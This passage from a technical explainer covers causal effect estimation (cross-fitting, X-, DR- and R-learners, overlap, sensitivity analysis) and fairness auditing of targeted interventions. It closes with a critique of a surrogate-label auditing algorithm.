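1. Split the people at random into, say, five equal parts.
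2. Set one part aside and train m₁, m₀ and e on the other four.
3. Use these models to compute φ for everyone in the part set aside.
4. Repeat until every part has had its turn.
5. Average all the scores. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of people.

*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016) combined cross-fitting with scores like φ into a general method. Ahrens and colleagues show the value of cross-fitting by simulating a related problem, estimating an effect from 200 instruments (variables that may shift the treatment but affect the outcome only through it). The true effect was zero. Without cross-fitting, boosted trees, a common machine-learning method, gave an average estimate of 0.37, and none of the 95% intervals from 1,000 simulated datasets included zero. With cross-fitting, the average was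 −0.02, and 96% of the intervals included zero.

The models must still be reasonably accurate. A common benchmark is that each model's typical error should shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of people. For 10,000 people, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, and the product of two errors of that size is 0.01, about as large as the random error from sampling. Ahrens and colleagues warn that no known method reaches this rate when there are many characteristics and the true relationships have no simplifying structure.

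Cross-fitting also doesn't fully remove the bias that arises when a team chooses a targeting rule and evaluates it on the same people. The rule partly fits chance patterns in that sample, so its estimated value is too high, and Li found that cross-fitting only the outcome model made this bias worse. Choosing the rule on some parts of the data and evaluating it on the others reduced the bias by 58–92%. But this measures the team's procedure for choosing rules, not the single rule that it would fit to all the data.

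### From an average to conditional effects

To learn who benefits, an analyst can estimate the effect for each person and then train a model to predict these estimates from x.

The X-learner, which Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, introduced, starts with the usual models m₁ and m₀. It then fills in an effect of Y − m₀(X) for each treated person and m₁(X) − Y for each untreated person, the same subtractions from which Kadıoğlu and Michalský derive their surrogate labels. One model, τ̂₁, learns to predict the filled-in effects of treated people, and another, τ̂₀, those of untreated people. The final estimate is usually

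τ̂(x) = e(x) × τ̂₀(x) + (1 − e(x)) × τ̂₁(x).

If few people got the treatment, e(x) is small and most of the weight falls on τ̂₁, which relies on m₀, the model trained on the many untreated people. Künzel and colleagues give an example with ten treated people, many untreated people and a treatment effect of exactly 1 for everyone. The untreated outcomes jump at two values of x. Ten treated people are too few to justify fitting more than a straight line to their outcomes, so the two-model approach finds jumps in the effect that don't exist. The X-learner subtracts m₀'s predictions from the ten observed outcomes, which cancels the jumps because they appear in both.

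They also applied the X-learner to a randomised trial in Michigan, where 38,218 registered voters got a letter saying that their neighbours would learn whether they had voted, and 191,243 got no letter. The letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points on average. The X-learner's estimates suggested mailing people who had voted in three of the last five elections, and that the letter may have backfired among a few who had voted only once. Simpler methods gave similar answers on the full data, and the X-learner did better only in simulations with smaller samples.

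The X-learner is not doubly robust, because it uses the propensity only to mix its two estimates, not to correct the outcome models. In the letter example with the wrong model, the filled-in effects would average 15 − 2 = 13 points for the treated half and 15 − 10 = 5 points for the untreated half. The X-learner would estimate the effect at 9 points.

The DR-learner trains its final model on φ instead, and would correctly give 5 points in this example. Kennedy (2020), in *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, trains the propensity model on one sample and the outcome models on a second, then computes the scores and fits the final model on a third. The three samples can swap roles. Kennedy compares the result with that of an analyst who could see both potential outcomes, and shows that the DR-learner's extra squared error is at most a constant multiple of the product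 of the squared errors of the propensity and outcome models.

In one of Kennedy's simulations, the treatment had no effect, but 90% of people with a positive value of the covariate x received it, compared with only 10% of those with a negative value. The outcomes followed a jagged curve in x. The two-model approach fits this curve separately for treated and untreated people, and each model fitted poorly where it had few people, so the approach found effects that didn't exist. The DR-learner had a much smaller error, and the X-learner's error was between the two.

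*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) describes a weakness of the DR-learner: dividing by a small propensity produces very large scores. The R-learner avoids this division. It predicts each person's outcome and treatment from x, subtracts those predictions from the actual values, and models how the leftover outcome varies with the leftover treatment.

No method has been consistently best in recent comparisons. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* covers 112 semi-simulated datasets and five real ones. The X-learner was among the best methods on the semi-simulated data, while the DR-learner and R-learner had the best average ranks on the real data. But the best single combination on the real data was the single-model approach with boosted trees. *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (Singh, 2026) used nearly 14 million records from the advertising company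 Criteo, 85% of them from the treated group. That imbalance should have favoured the X-learner, but the single-model approach had a slightly higher Qini score (0.376 against 0.362). Singh didn't test the DR-learner. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) still treats the X- and R-learners as strong choices, based on earlier simulations.

These results provide little evidence about correcting for non-random treatment. Assignment in the Criteo data was close to random. On real data, the ranking scores in *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* are unadjusted differences between treated and untreated people, which are reliable only if assignment was random.

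### When a system treats exactly its top-ranked people

All of these methods require overlap, which many deployed systems eliminate. Suppose a programme ranks 10,000 people and treats exactly the top 1,000. The propensity is 1 for those people and 0 for the other 9,000. Weighting needs untreated people in the top group to represent the rest of that group, but there are none.

Suppose a programme treats everyone ranked above a cut-off and no one below it, and 30% of the top group respond, compared with 10% of the others. The treatment may have had no effect, because 30% of the top group would have responded anyway, or it may have raised their response rate from 10% to 30%. The records would be identical in both cases, however many people the programme covers, so no reweighting can distinguish them. An outcome model can still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from people below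 the cut-off. A threshold design, which compares people just above and just below the cut-off, can estimate the effect there but not elsewhere.

Skilful targeting worsens the problem of limited overlap between treated and untreated patients. *Defining Expertise* (2024) proves that the more expert a decision-maker is, the less overlap there can be. A perfect expert, like Ding's "perfect doctor", always makes the same decision for the same kind of patient, so there is no overlap.

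### Random exceptions and what they cost

A team can restore overlap by making a few random exceptions to its selection rule. Suppose it treats each of the 1,000 selected people with probability 0.9 and each of the other 9,000 with probability 0.05. On average, 100 selected people go untreated and 450 of the others get the treatment. The team knows the propensities because it set them, so the doubly robust estimate is close to the true effect in large samples even if the outcome models are poor.

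Weighting makes the estimate noisier. Each of the 450 has a weight of 1/0.05 = 20. If each has a 10% chance of responding, the expected number of responders is 45, but the actual number typically varies by about 6 in either direction. With simple weighting, each responder adds 20/10,000 = 0.2 percentage points to the estimated effect, so this variation alone produces a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The doubly robust score multiplies only the prediction error by 20, not the whole outcome, so good predictions reduce the noise.

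Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, give the general formula. The lowest variance that an estimate of the average effect τ from n people can achieve in large samples is V/n, where

V = E[Var(Y(1) | X)/e(X) + Var(Y(0) | X)/(1 − e(X)) + (τ(X) − τ)²].

The propensities don't affect the last term. If outcomes vary equally with and without treatment, the rest of V is proportional to the average of 1/e + 1/(1 − e).

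| Probability of treatment | 1/e + 1/(1 − e) | People needed, relative to a coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 0.9 (selected people) | 11.1 | 2.8 times |
| 0.05 (everyone else) | 21.1 | 5.3 times |
| 0.01 | 101.0 | 25 times |

The figure for this programme averages about 20 over all 10,000 people, so the programme needs five times as many people as a coin-flip trial to reach the same precision. With response rates near 10%, the standard error is about 1.3 points, compared with 0.6 for a coin-flip trial of the same size. Capping the weights at 10 would reduce the noise in simple weighting, but it would bias the estimate because the 450 people would represent only 4,500 of the 9,000.

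Better designs vary the probability of treatment from person to person. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) considers treating the 5% of subscribers most likely to cancel, and adds noise that lowers the chance of treatment for those at the top of the ranking and raises it for those at the bottom. Wilder and Welle calculate the probabilities that minimise the variance, given a budget and a minimum level of targeting. They tested these designs on records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for 9,213 people eligible for housing assistance and 76,052 people released from jail. The designs could often reach people in need 90% as well as the best possible targeting, with less than twice the sample of a randomised trial. Wilder and Welle had to simulate the treatment effects, but they got similar results when they assumed different effects.

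The amount of data a team needs also depends on which new rule it wants to evaluate. In the sharpest setting Li tested, weighting failed in 8% of cases when the old system had used the same score as the new rule, and in 32% when it had used an unrelated score. With the unrelated score, the old system had rarely done what the new rule would do.

Analysts can check for this problem with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the programme above, the 1,350 treated people provide about as much information as 550 equally weighted ones. Li found that a low effective sample size was a good warning of large errors across different sets of records, but a weak guide to which rule to trust within one set. When the propensity model gave everyone the same value, higher effective sample sizes went with larger errors.

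### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Neither double robustness nor cross-fitting corrects for a common cause that nobody recorded. If the hospital hadn't recorded stone size, a propensity model could correctly put everyone's chance of open surgery at about 50%, and the outcome models could correctly predict success rates of 78% and 83%, but the doubly robust estimate would still be −5 points instead of 5.

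In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst works out how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a result. Suppose that the cause is either present or absent, and that it raises the chance of a good outcome by δ whether or not the person gets the treatment. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, it is present in a share p₁ of those treated and p₀ of those untreated. Then

estimated effect = true effect + δ × (p₁ − p₀).

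In Kou's telemonitoring study, controlled blood pressure was 5.2 percentage points more common among participants than among similar non-participants. Suppose that being careful about taking pills raises the chance of control by 20 points. If careful patients were 26 points more common among participants (63% against 37%, for example), this imbalance would account for the whole difference, because 0.20 × 0.26 = 0.052. If careful patients were only 10 points more common, the true effect would be 3.2 points.

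The same hidden cause could explain the whole 19-point difference in the top tenth of Kou's ranking only if the gap were at least 95 points. A gap of 40 points would be enough to bring the lower end of the interval around that difference, about 8 points, to zero. Smaller gaps would be enough if carefulness matters more for these patients than for others, which it may.

The formula assumes that the hidden cause has the same effect with and without treatment. Ding and Tyler VanderWeele derived a bound that avoids this assumption by using ratios. Blood pressure was uncontrolled in 31.0% of non-participants and 25.8% of participants, a ratio R of 1.20. A hidden cause that is equally strong in both respects can explain this away only if its strength is at least

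R + √[R × (R − 1)] ≈ 1.7.

Statisticians call this threshold the E-value. Here, carelessness about pills would have to make uncontrolled blood pressure at least 1.7 times as likely, and be at least 1.7 times as common among non-participants. Both are plausible for a programme that patients choose to join, so the average benefit could be spurious. By contrast, early studies of smoking and lung cancer found ratios of around ten, for which the threshold is above 19.

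## Auditing whether an intervention treats groups fairly

An intervention that helps people on average can still serve one group much worse than another. To find out whether it does, an auditor chooses which groups to compare and what to measure in each, then checks whether that measure can be estimated from the available data. Auditors often have to rule out the measure they wanted because the data are insufficient.

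### Choosing the groups and the question

Auditors usually take the groups they compare from discrimination law, which covers traits such as age, sex and race, but organisations often have no record of who belongs to which group. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) considers auditors who have several datasets, none of which holds every variable they need. It calculates the fairness measure for every combined dataset that fits the separate ones, and reports the range. In tests on 25,000 pairs of datasets, the range always contained the true value, although many of the possible combinations were unrealistic.

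The next choice is the question. Each one needs more from the data than the one above it.

| Question | Measure for each group | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the programme select? | Selection rate | A list of the people selected |
| Who benefits? | Average treatment effect | A holdout, or a doubly robust estimate |
| Does it reach people in need? | Share selected, among people who would do badly without treatment | A holdout that covers selected and unselected people |
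| Whom does it wrongly pass over? | True positive rate | The number of persuadables, which no trial determines |

### Whom the programme selects

Suppose groups A and B have 500 people each, and a programme draws 50 from each group by lot. The selection rate is 10% in both, so the programme satisfies "demographic parity", which requires equal selection rates. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) measures departures from parity as the gap between the highest and lowest group selection rates.

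Others use a ratio. In 1978 US federal agencies adopted the 80% rule for hiring, under which they would generally treat a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A programme that selected 40 people from A (8%) and 60 from B (12%) would have a ratio of 67% and would fail the test.

The rule is unreliable for small programmes. If the programme had drawn 100 names at random from a single list of all 1,000 people, the split between groups would vary by chance, and a split of 44 to 56 is enough to fail. About a quarter of fair lotteries like this would fail the rule.

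Failing the rule does not settle the legal question either. Idan and Li (2025), in *Responsible Uplift Modeling*, describe a three-part test from US case law. A policy is open to challenge if it affects a minority group disproportionately and has no substantial justification. Even a justified policy can lose if a feasible alternative would have less adverse impact. (In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give such cases low priority.)

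Selecting two groups at the same rate doesn't guarantee that they benefit equally. Idan and Li imagine Amazon promoting a new service by sending coupons for its grocery chain, Whole Foods, to equal shares of Black customers and other customers. Premium grocery shops are scarce in Black neighbourhoods, so the coupon is worth less to the people who live there, and fewer of them would sign up.

### Who benefits

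The auditor compares benefits by estimating the average effect in each group, from a holdout or from doubly robust scores. Suppose 10% of group A respond without treatment and 20% with it, while in group B the figures are 40% and 50%. The average effect is 10 percentage points in both groups.

Whether these benefits are equal depends on the scale. Treatment doubles the response rate in A and raises it by only a quarter in B, so A gains more by that ratio. But B gains more if we compare the share who fail to respond, which falls by a ninth in A, from 90% to 80%, and by a sixth in B, from 60% to 50%. The benefits are equal in percentage points, which have the advantage of converting directly into numbers of people. Treating 100 people in either group produces 10 extra responses.

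Effects often differ between groups. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) examine supervised release in Cook County, Illinois, where defendants awaiting trial could go home under electronic monitoring. For a time, the county recommended supervision for people with a high predicted risk of missing court or committing a new crime. Using a score related to the doubly robust score, Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision did more to prevent missed court dates among white non-Hispanic defendants than among Black or white Hispanic defendants. A rule based only on risk would therefore put people from different groups under the same surveillance with different results. However, judges made the decisions and may have relied on information missing from the records, so hidden common causes could bias the estimates. An auditor could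 also check whether an AI safeguard prevents more harm among some groups of users than others.

### Whom the programme wrongly passes over

The true positive rate is the share of a group's persuadables that the programme selected. In *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) prove that even a perfect randomised trial generally cannot identify this rate.

Let r₁ and r₀ be a group's response rates with and without treatment. Since the average effect is the share of persuadables minus the share of people put off,

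p = r₁ − r₀ + d,

where p is the share of persuadables and d is the share whom treatment puts off. A trial measures r₁ and r₀ but not d. It does limit d, because people whom treatment puts off would respond without it (so d cannot exceed r₀) and would not respond with it (so d cannot exceed 1 − r₁). When the average effect is positive, this means

r₁ − r₀ ≤ p ≤ r₁ − r₀ + min(r₀, 1 − r₁).

The upper limit is 10% + 10% = 20% in group A and 10% + 40% = 50% in group B. The table shows the two extremes for each group of 500.

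| Type | A, fewest persuadables | A, most | B, fewest | B, most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadables | 50 | 100 | 50 | 250 |
| Put off by treatment | 0 | 50 | 0 | 200 |
| Sure things | 50 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Lost causes | 400 | 350 | 250 | 50 |

Both columns for A produce response rates of 10% and 20%, and both columns for B produce 40% and 50%.

A lottery selects about 10% of every type of person, so its true positive rate is 10% in both groups, however many persuadables each group contains. But it leaves out between 45 and 90 persuadables in group A and between 45 and 225 in group B.

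The true positive rate also becomes uncertain when a model does the selecting. Suppose a model selects 50 people from each group. In both groups, a trial that randomises treatment among everyone finds an effect of 28 percentage points for the people the model selects and 8 points for the rest. Suppose also that without treatment, 10% of people in A and 40% in B respond, whether or not the model selects them. The model's true positive rate could then be anywhere from 15% to 35% in A and from 6% to 45% in B, even though the model appears to work equally well for both groups.

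The 6% comes from assuming that treatment puts off none of the people the model selected and 40% of everyone else in B. The 50 selected people then include 14 persuadables (28%) and the other 450 include 216 (48%), so the model has found 14 of the 230 persuadables in B.

Better records can narrow these ranges. Suppose half of group B has a response rate of 0% without treatment and 10% with it, and the other half has rates of 80% and 90%. Treatment cannot put off anyone in the first half, since none of them would respond without it. It can put off at most 10% of the second half, since the other 90% respond when treated. At most 5% of the whole group is therefore put off, so persuadables are 10% to 15% of B, compared with 10% to 50% before. Characteristics that predict the outcome well are therefore useful to an auditor even if they predict the effect poorly.

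Many auditors instead predict who is persuadable and treat the predictions as the truth. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) works out the error this causes in a related setting, where the true label is known for selected people and partly guessed for everyone else. The calculated true positive rate equals the real rate multiplied by the ratio of real to recorded positives. If that ratio differs between groups, an auditor can find a gap that does not exist or miss a real one.

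### Assuming that treatment puts nobody off

The ranges disappear if treatment puts nobody off. Then d = 0, and persuadables make up exactly 10% of both groups. Kallus and Zhou show that under this assumption

true positive rate = share selected × (average effect among the selected) / (average effect in the group).

For the model above, this is 0.1 × 28/10 = 28% in both groups. The right-hand side is also the selected people's share of the gain from treating the whole group. An auditor can report that share without assuming anything about people whom treatment deters, but cannot then call it a true positive rate.

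Kallus and Zhou consider the assumption reasonable for many interventions that give people something useful. Data can refute it but not confirm it. If treatment clearly lowers the response rate for some kind of person, it must deter some of those people from responding. Even if it raises the rate for every kind, it may still deter some people within each.

They therefore suggest capping the share whom treatment can put off among any kind of person, and recalculating the limits as the cap rises. For the same model the results are:

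| Largest share put off | True positive rate in A | True positive rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28% | 28% |
| 2% | 24–29% | 24–29% |
| 5% | 19–31% | 19–31% |
| No cap | 15–35% | 6–45% |

With a cap of 2%, the two groups' rates could differ by nearly 6 points in either direction. With no cap, B's rate could be 31 points higher than A's or 28 points lower.

Kallus and Zhou applied the method to a French trial that had randomly assigned job-seekers to a public job-training programme, a private one or neither. They compared the public programme's 3,385 participants with the control group, about 7,950 people in total. The programme raised the success rate by 2.3 percentage points. They trained an uplift model on half of the data and used the other half to audit rules that would treat everyone whose predicted effect was above a given threshold. They averaged the results over 50 random splits.

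Because the average effect was small, the limits widened quickly as the assumed share of people put off by the programme rose. If the programme puts nobody off, 2.3% of job-seekers are persuadable. If it puts off 1%, 3.3% are, an increase of more than 40%. The true positive rates differed little or not at all by nationality or gender. They differed by as much as 10 percentage points by age, with older persuadables less likely to get a place than those under 26. The model was also more likely to rank a young person who would not benefit above an older person who would than to make the opposite mistake.

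The audit is better evidence that the method works than that French job training would disadvantage older people. Kallus and Zhou ignored regional differences in the chance of assignment and left out some characteristics that an agency would be unlikely to use. A training course can also delay someone's search for work, so if the outcome is finding a job soon, the assumption that the course never prevents that outcome is doubtful.

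### Auditing by need when records are incomplete

An auditor who cannot identify the persuadables can measure need instead. A person is needy if their outcome without treatment would be bad, whether or not treatment would improve it, so the needy consist of the persuadables and the lost causes. Need depends only on Y(0), so a holdout that includes both selected and unselected people identifies the share of needy people whom a programme selects.

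Often there is no holdout, and doctors or caseworkers chose whom to treat using information that never reached the records. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) shows that an auditor can still put bounds on the treatment rate among the needy by using data from before the treatment existed. Nobody got the treatment then, so every recorded outcome is Y(0), and the auditor can see how much need there is among each kind of person.

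Suppose that 90 of 100 patients would die without a drug, and that doctors gave it to 50. At most 10 of the 50 would have survived anyway, so at least 40 were needy. The treatment rate among the needy is between 40/90 and 50/90, or 44% to 56%, however the doctors chose. In general, if a share t of people got the treatment and a share n is needy,

max(0, t + n − 1)/n ≤ treatment rate among the needy ≤ min(t, n)/n.

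When need is rare, these limits may not rule out any rate. With 10 needy patients and 50 treated, for example, the rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Calculating the limits for each kind of patient and then averaging them narrows the range, for the same reason that better records narrowed the range of persuadables.

Byun and colleagues used this approach to study Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, with US records of about 7.1 million people who had tested positive. They focused on eligible outpatients, few of whom die. To get narrower limits, they assumed that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the chance of treatment differs by at most a factor of γ between those who would die untreated and those who would survive. Setting γ = 1 assumes that the records contain everything relevant, while larger values allow for stronger hidden causes.

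Needy Black patients got Paxlovid less often than needy white patients for every γ up to 1.12, and less often than needy Asian patients up to 1.2. Beyond those values the ranges overlap, and the data no longer establish a gap. Byun and colleagues found that diabetes, a known risk factor, changed the chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09. A hidden cause would have to affect treatment only slightly more than diabetes does to leave the gap with white patients uncertain.

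The method also assumes that the risk of death for a given kind of patient did not change between the two periods. This is questionable because Paxlovid reached US patients in the winter of 2021–22, just as the Omicron variant was spreading. If the risk changed differently across racial groups, the comparison could be wrong. The finding also does not show how many lives equal access would have saved, because some needy patients would die even with the drug. Byun and colleagues note that auditing access among patients whom the drug would save requires much stronger assumptions.

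### When the recorded outcome is biased

All these measures depend on the recorded outcome meaning the same thing in every group. When it does not, the audit has label bias.

The best-known case is a model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the health systems used this risk score as a measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally ill white patients.

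Correcting the model against the biased label can make things worse. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, tested this on data released by Obermeyer's team, 48,784 synthetic patient-years built to resemble the original records. Under a model that ignored race, Black and white patients with the same score had different spending. Adding race as an input removed that gap around the threshold for considering a patient for the programme, so an auditor who looked only at spending would have approved the change. But the change widened the gap in chronic conditions between Black and white patients with the same score. Mhasawade and colleagues could detect this only because they had a second measure of health, which they assumed to be unbiased.

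Randomisation does not remove label bias. Suppose a programme raises the rate of good outcomes by 10 percentage points in both groups, but clinics record 90% of the good outcomes in group A and 60% of those in group B, whether or not patients are treated. A perfect trial would then measure effects of 9 points in A and 6 points in B. An uplift model trained on these records would favour A, and an audit against the same records would support that choice. The remedy is to check the records of a random sample from each group against a better measure, such as a medical examination.

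### Small groups

An audit also needs enough people in each group. With 400 treated and 400 untreated people in group A, the standard error of the effect is

√[(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9)/400] = 0.025,

so the 95% interval is about 5 points either side of the estimate. In group B, where response rates are closer to 50%, it is about 7 points either side. The difference between the two effects has an interval of more than 8 points either side, which is nearly as large as the effects themselves. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the groups' effects would require about 2,300 people per arm in each group, or more than 9,000 in total. The lottery for 50 places would provide far less information, with an interval of about 11 points either side in A and 15 in B.

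A finding of "no significant difference" from such an audit is therefore weak evidence of fairness. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) recommends setting a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap, in advance, and distinguishes certifying a violation from screening for one. Certifying a violation requires strong evidence that the gap exceeds the tolerance, because a false accusation is harmful. Screening accepts more false alarms to miss fewer real problems. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the estimated gap is 10, with an interval from 2 to 18. The auditor cannot certify a violation, because the true gap may be only 2 points, but has good reason to investigate further.

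Statistical methods can help when an audit has enough people but too few labels. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) consider models that detect disease from medical records, where an expert may need ten minutes to label one discharge summary. Their method learns from a small labelled sample how to predict the missing labels, then uses the predictions across a much larger unlabelled sample. In an audit of a model for detecting depression, this cut the variance of the estimates by up to 64%, equivalent to having nearly three times as many labels. The method requires true labels for a random sample of patients, so it cannot estimate the number of persuadables, because there are no true labels for who is persuadable.

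### Which standard is right

Equal selection, equal benefit and equal error rates usually conflict. In the earlier example, group A has 20 persuadables among 100 people and group B has 40 among 100. With 30 places for each group, a perfect model would select all 20 persuadables in A but only 30 of the 40 in B. The selection rates would be equal, but the true positive rates would be 100% and 75%. Equalising the true positive rates would require giving B twice as many places as A. "Equalised odds" is stricter because it requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates.

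The case for equal selection is strongest when the intervention is valuable in itself. Kallus and Zhou point out that job training may enrich people's lives even if it doesn't lead to a job within six months. Members of one group can therefore reasonably object if the other group gets more of the places that go to people the training wouldn't help find work.

The argument for equal true positive rates is that people who would benefit from an intervention have a claim to it, regardless of their group. But comparing these rates takes as given who would benefit. Job training may help one group less because employers discriminate against its members, or because its members tend to seek jobs for which the training is less useful. Kallus and Zhou argue that the first reason is a problem in its own right, while the second may not be. The same rates are consistent with both.

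Others would put the worst-off first, even if the total benefit is smaller. This matters because the people most in need are often not those who would benefit most. Liu and colleagues describe a US programme that required unemployed people to attend job services if a model predicted that they would claim unemployment benefits for a long time. The predicted length of unemployment was largely unrelated to how much the services helped. An agency could defend giving priority to the people likely to be unemployed longest as help for the worst-off, but not as the most efficient use of the money. Liu and colleagues want agencies to make that moral argument openly when they target by risk.

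Idan and Li go further by trying to equalise final outcomes, whatever caused the differences. They trained a neural network to predict each person's outcome with and without treatment, and penalised it when the predicted outcomes differed between groups. They measured imbalance as the difference between the groups' shares among people with good outcomes. In data from a door-to-door campaign to improve attitudes towards transgender people, the penalty reduced the imbalance between age groups from 0.19 to 0.04, and the share of good outcomes stayed at 0.83. In a marketing dataset, it reduced the imbalance between women and other customers from 0.26 to 0.06, while the share of good outcomes fell from 0.60 to 0.59. These results suggest that greater equality need not reduce the share of good outcomes much, but the reported figures have no confidence intervals.

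Equal outcomes can be a poor test of the intervention itself. In the lottery example, 55 people in group A and 205 in group B have good outcomes, an imbalance of 0.58. Giving all 100 places to A would change the totals to 60 and 200. This would reduce the imbalance only to 0.54, because nearly all of it existed before the programme began. An organisation could also reduce the imbalance by making B worse off without helping A, a problem philosophers call the "levelling-down" objection.

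*Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems* (Sariola, 2025) reports a related problem in hiring. The data came from an experiment in which employers received job applications that differed only in the applicant's age, so any difference in callbacks was due to age. When Sariola altered the data to make one group better qualified, popular methods for equalising outcomes began to discriminate.

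No calculation can decide between these standards, but some of the standards are easier to audit. A large enough holdout identifies the average effect in each group and the treatment rate among the needy. A true positive rate also depends on an assumption about how many people the treatment puts off, so an auditor who reports one should give its range. Some critics of targeting, whom Kallus and Zhou cite, would rather add places, arguing that more resources would do more good than even the most efficient rationing.

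## Using predicted labels in place of the missing outcomes

Kallus and Zhou's method may only tell an auditor that a true positive rate lies between 6% and 45%, a range that is hard to act on. Kadıoğlu and Michalský, of the investment company Fidelity, aim to provide a single figure instead. Their algorithm, first presented in a short paper in 2021, uses data from a finished campaign to predict whether each person should have been treated. An auditor then compares these predictions, called surrogate labels, with the list of people the programme selected, and calculates each group's true and false positive rates.

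### How the algorithm labels people

The algorithm needs the two models of the two-model approach, m₁ and m₀, and the results of a campaign.

1. Before the campaign, compute m₁(x) − m₀(x) for everyone and rank people by it.
2. Treat the people at the top of the ranking, as many as the budget allows.
3. When the campaign ends, look up everyone's outcome Y and update their recorded characteristics.
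4. Give each treated person the score Y − m₀(x), the observed outcome minus the predicted untreated outcome. Give each untreated person the score m₁(x) − Y, the predicted treated outcome minus the observed one.
5. Rank everyone again by the new score. Label the people at the top "should have been treated", using as many labels as there were treated people, and label the rest "should not have been treated".

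Suppose the models predict that a customer has a 20% chance of buying with a coupon and a 10% chance without one. If she gets the coupon, her score is 0.9 if she buys and −0.1 if she doesn't. If she gets no coupon, her score is −0.8 if she buys and 0.2 if she doesn't. Only treated people who respond and untreated people who don't can score above zero.

This pattern makes sense. A treated person who does not respond cannot be a persuadable, and neither can an untreated person who responds. But treated responders include both persuadables and sure things, and untreated non-responders include both persuadables and lost causes. The algorithm can tell them apart only by using the two models' predictions.

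### A fair lottery that appears unfair

The earlier lottery for groups A and B is a useful test because we know its true positive rate is 10% in both. It treats 50 of the 500 people in each group, and treatment raises the response rate from 10% to 20% in A and from 40% to 50% in B. If the models predict all four response rates exactly, the algorithm has 100 labels to assign.

| Group, treatment and response | Score | People | Labelled "should have been treated" |
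|---|---|---|---|
| A, treated, responded | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| B, treated, responded | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 25 | 25 |
| B, untreated, did not respond | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 270 | 65 |
| A, untreated, did not respond | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 | 405 | 0 |
| Everyone else | below 0 | 290 | 0 |

In group A, all 10 people with the label got the treatment, so the measured true positive rate is 100%. In group B, 25 of the 90 people with the label got it, so the rate is 28%. An auditor would conclude that the lottery treated everyone it should have in group A but missed nearly three quarters of the people it should have treated in group B.

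The error comes from how the labels use outcomes. A treated person who doesn't respond scores below zero, so treated people can count as correctly chosen only if they respond, whether or not the treatment caused the response. If treatment stops nobody from responding, 5 of the 10 treated responders in A and 20 of the 25 in B would have responded without it.

The other 65 labels go to untreated people who did not respond. Their score is m₁(x), the predicted chance of responding if treated, so the algorithm repeats the mistake of response models, which pick the people most likely to respond. It gives all 65 labels to people in group B, although treatment has the same average effect in both groups. If treatment deters nobody from responding, only about 21 of the 100 labelled people are persuadables.

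The algorithm would produce almost the same rates for a treatment that did nothing. Suppose response rates are 10% in A and 40% in B with or without treatment, and the models predict this correctly. The algorithm would label as persuadable 5 treated responders in A, 20 treated responders in B and 75 untreated non-responders in B. The measured true positive rates would be 100% in A and 21% in B, even though there may be no persuadables in either group.

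Ranking each group separately doesn't solve the problem. With 50 labels per group, 10 of the 50 labelled people in A got the treatment, and 25 of the 50 in B, so the rates are 20% and 50% and the apparent disadvantage moves to group A. These are just the response rates among treated people, which marketers were already putting in their campaign reports. A rate that seems to measure good targeting is the same as this response rate whenever there are as many labels as treated people and every treated responder gets one.

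Künzel and colleagues avoid this problem in the X-learner by averaging the same scores over similar people, and the averages are correct if m₁ and m₀ are. They also show that the conditional effect is the best prediction of one person's effect from recorded characteristics, as measured by squared error. In the lottery example, the raw scores do worse than the conditional effect, even though they also use the person's outcome. If nobody is put off, predicting an effect of 0.1 for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.09, while the raw scores give 0.20.

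### The comparison with doubly robust estimation

Kadıoğlu and Michalský describe their method as a special case of doubly robust estimation. For a treated person, the doubly robust score is

φ = m₁(X) − m₀(X) + [Y − m₁(X)]/e(X).

The surrogate score equals φ when everyone who got the treatment was certain to get it and everyone else was certain not to. For a treated person, setting the propensity e(X) to 1 cancels m₁ and leaves Y − m₀(X). For an untreated person, setting it to 0 leaves m₁(X) − Y.

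A system that treats exactly its top-ranked people has these propensities, so the algebra supports the claim. But they leave no overlap, so one correct model is no longer guaranteed to be enough.

When there is overlap, the surrogate score makes no use of it. Among people with the same characteristics, the error in its average is

e × (μ₀ − m₀) + (1 − e) × (m₁ − μ₁),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the true average outcomes with and without treatment. In the earlier letter example, where the model predicted 2% instead of 10% without the letter, the error is 0.5 × 8 = 4 percentage points. The surrogate scores therefore average 9 points, as the X-learner's estimate did, while the doubly robust score gives the true 5.

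Kadıoğlu and Michalský defend the simpler score as more practical. A doubly robust analysis requires training new models after the campaign, which takes work and can introduce new errors. Their algorithm reuses two models the organisation already has, and one of the two values in each subtraction is an observed outcome. They consider this especially valuable when data are sparse, because splitting a small campaign's data into training and test sets would leave too little for either.

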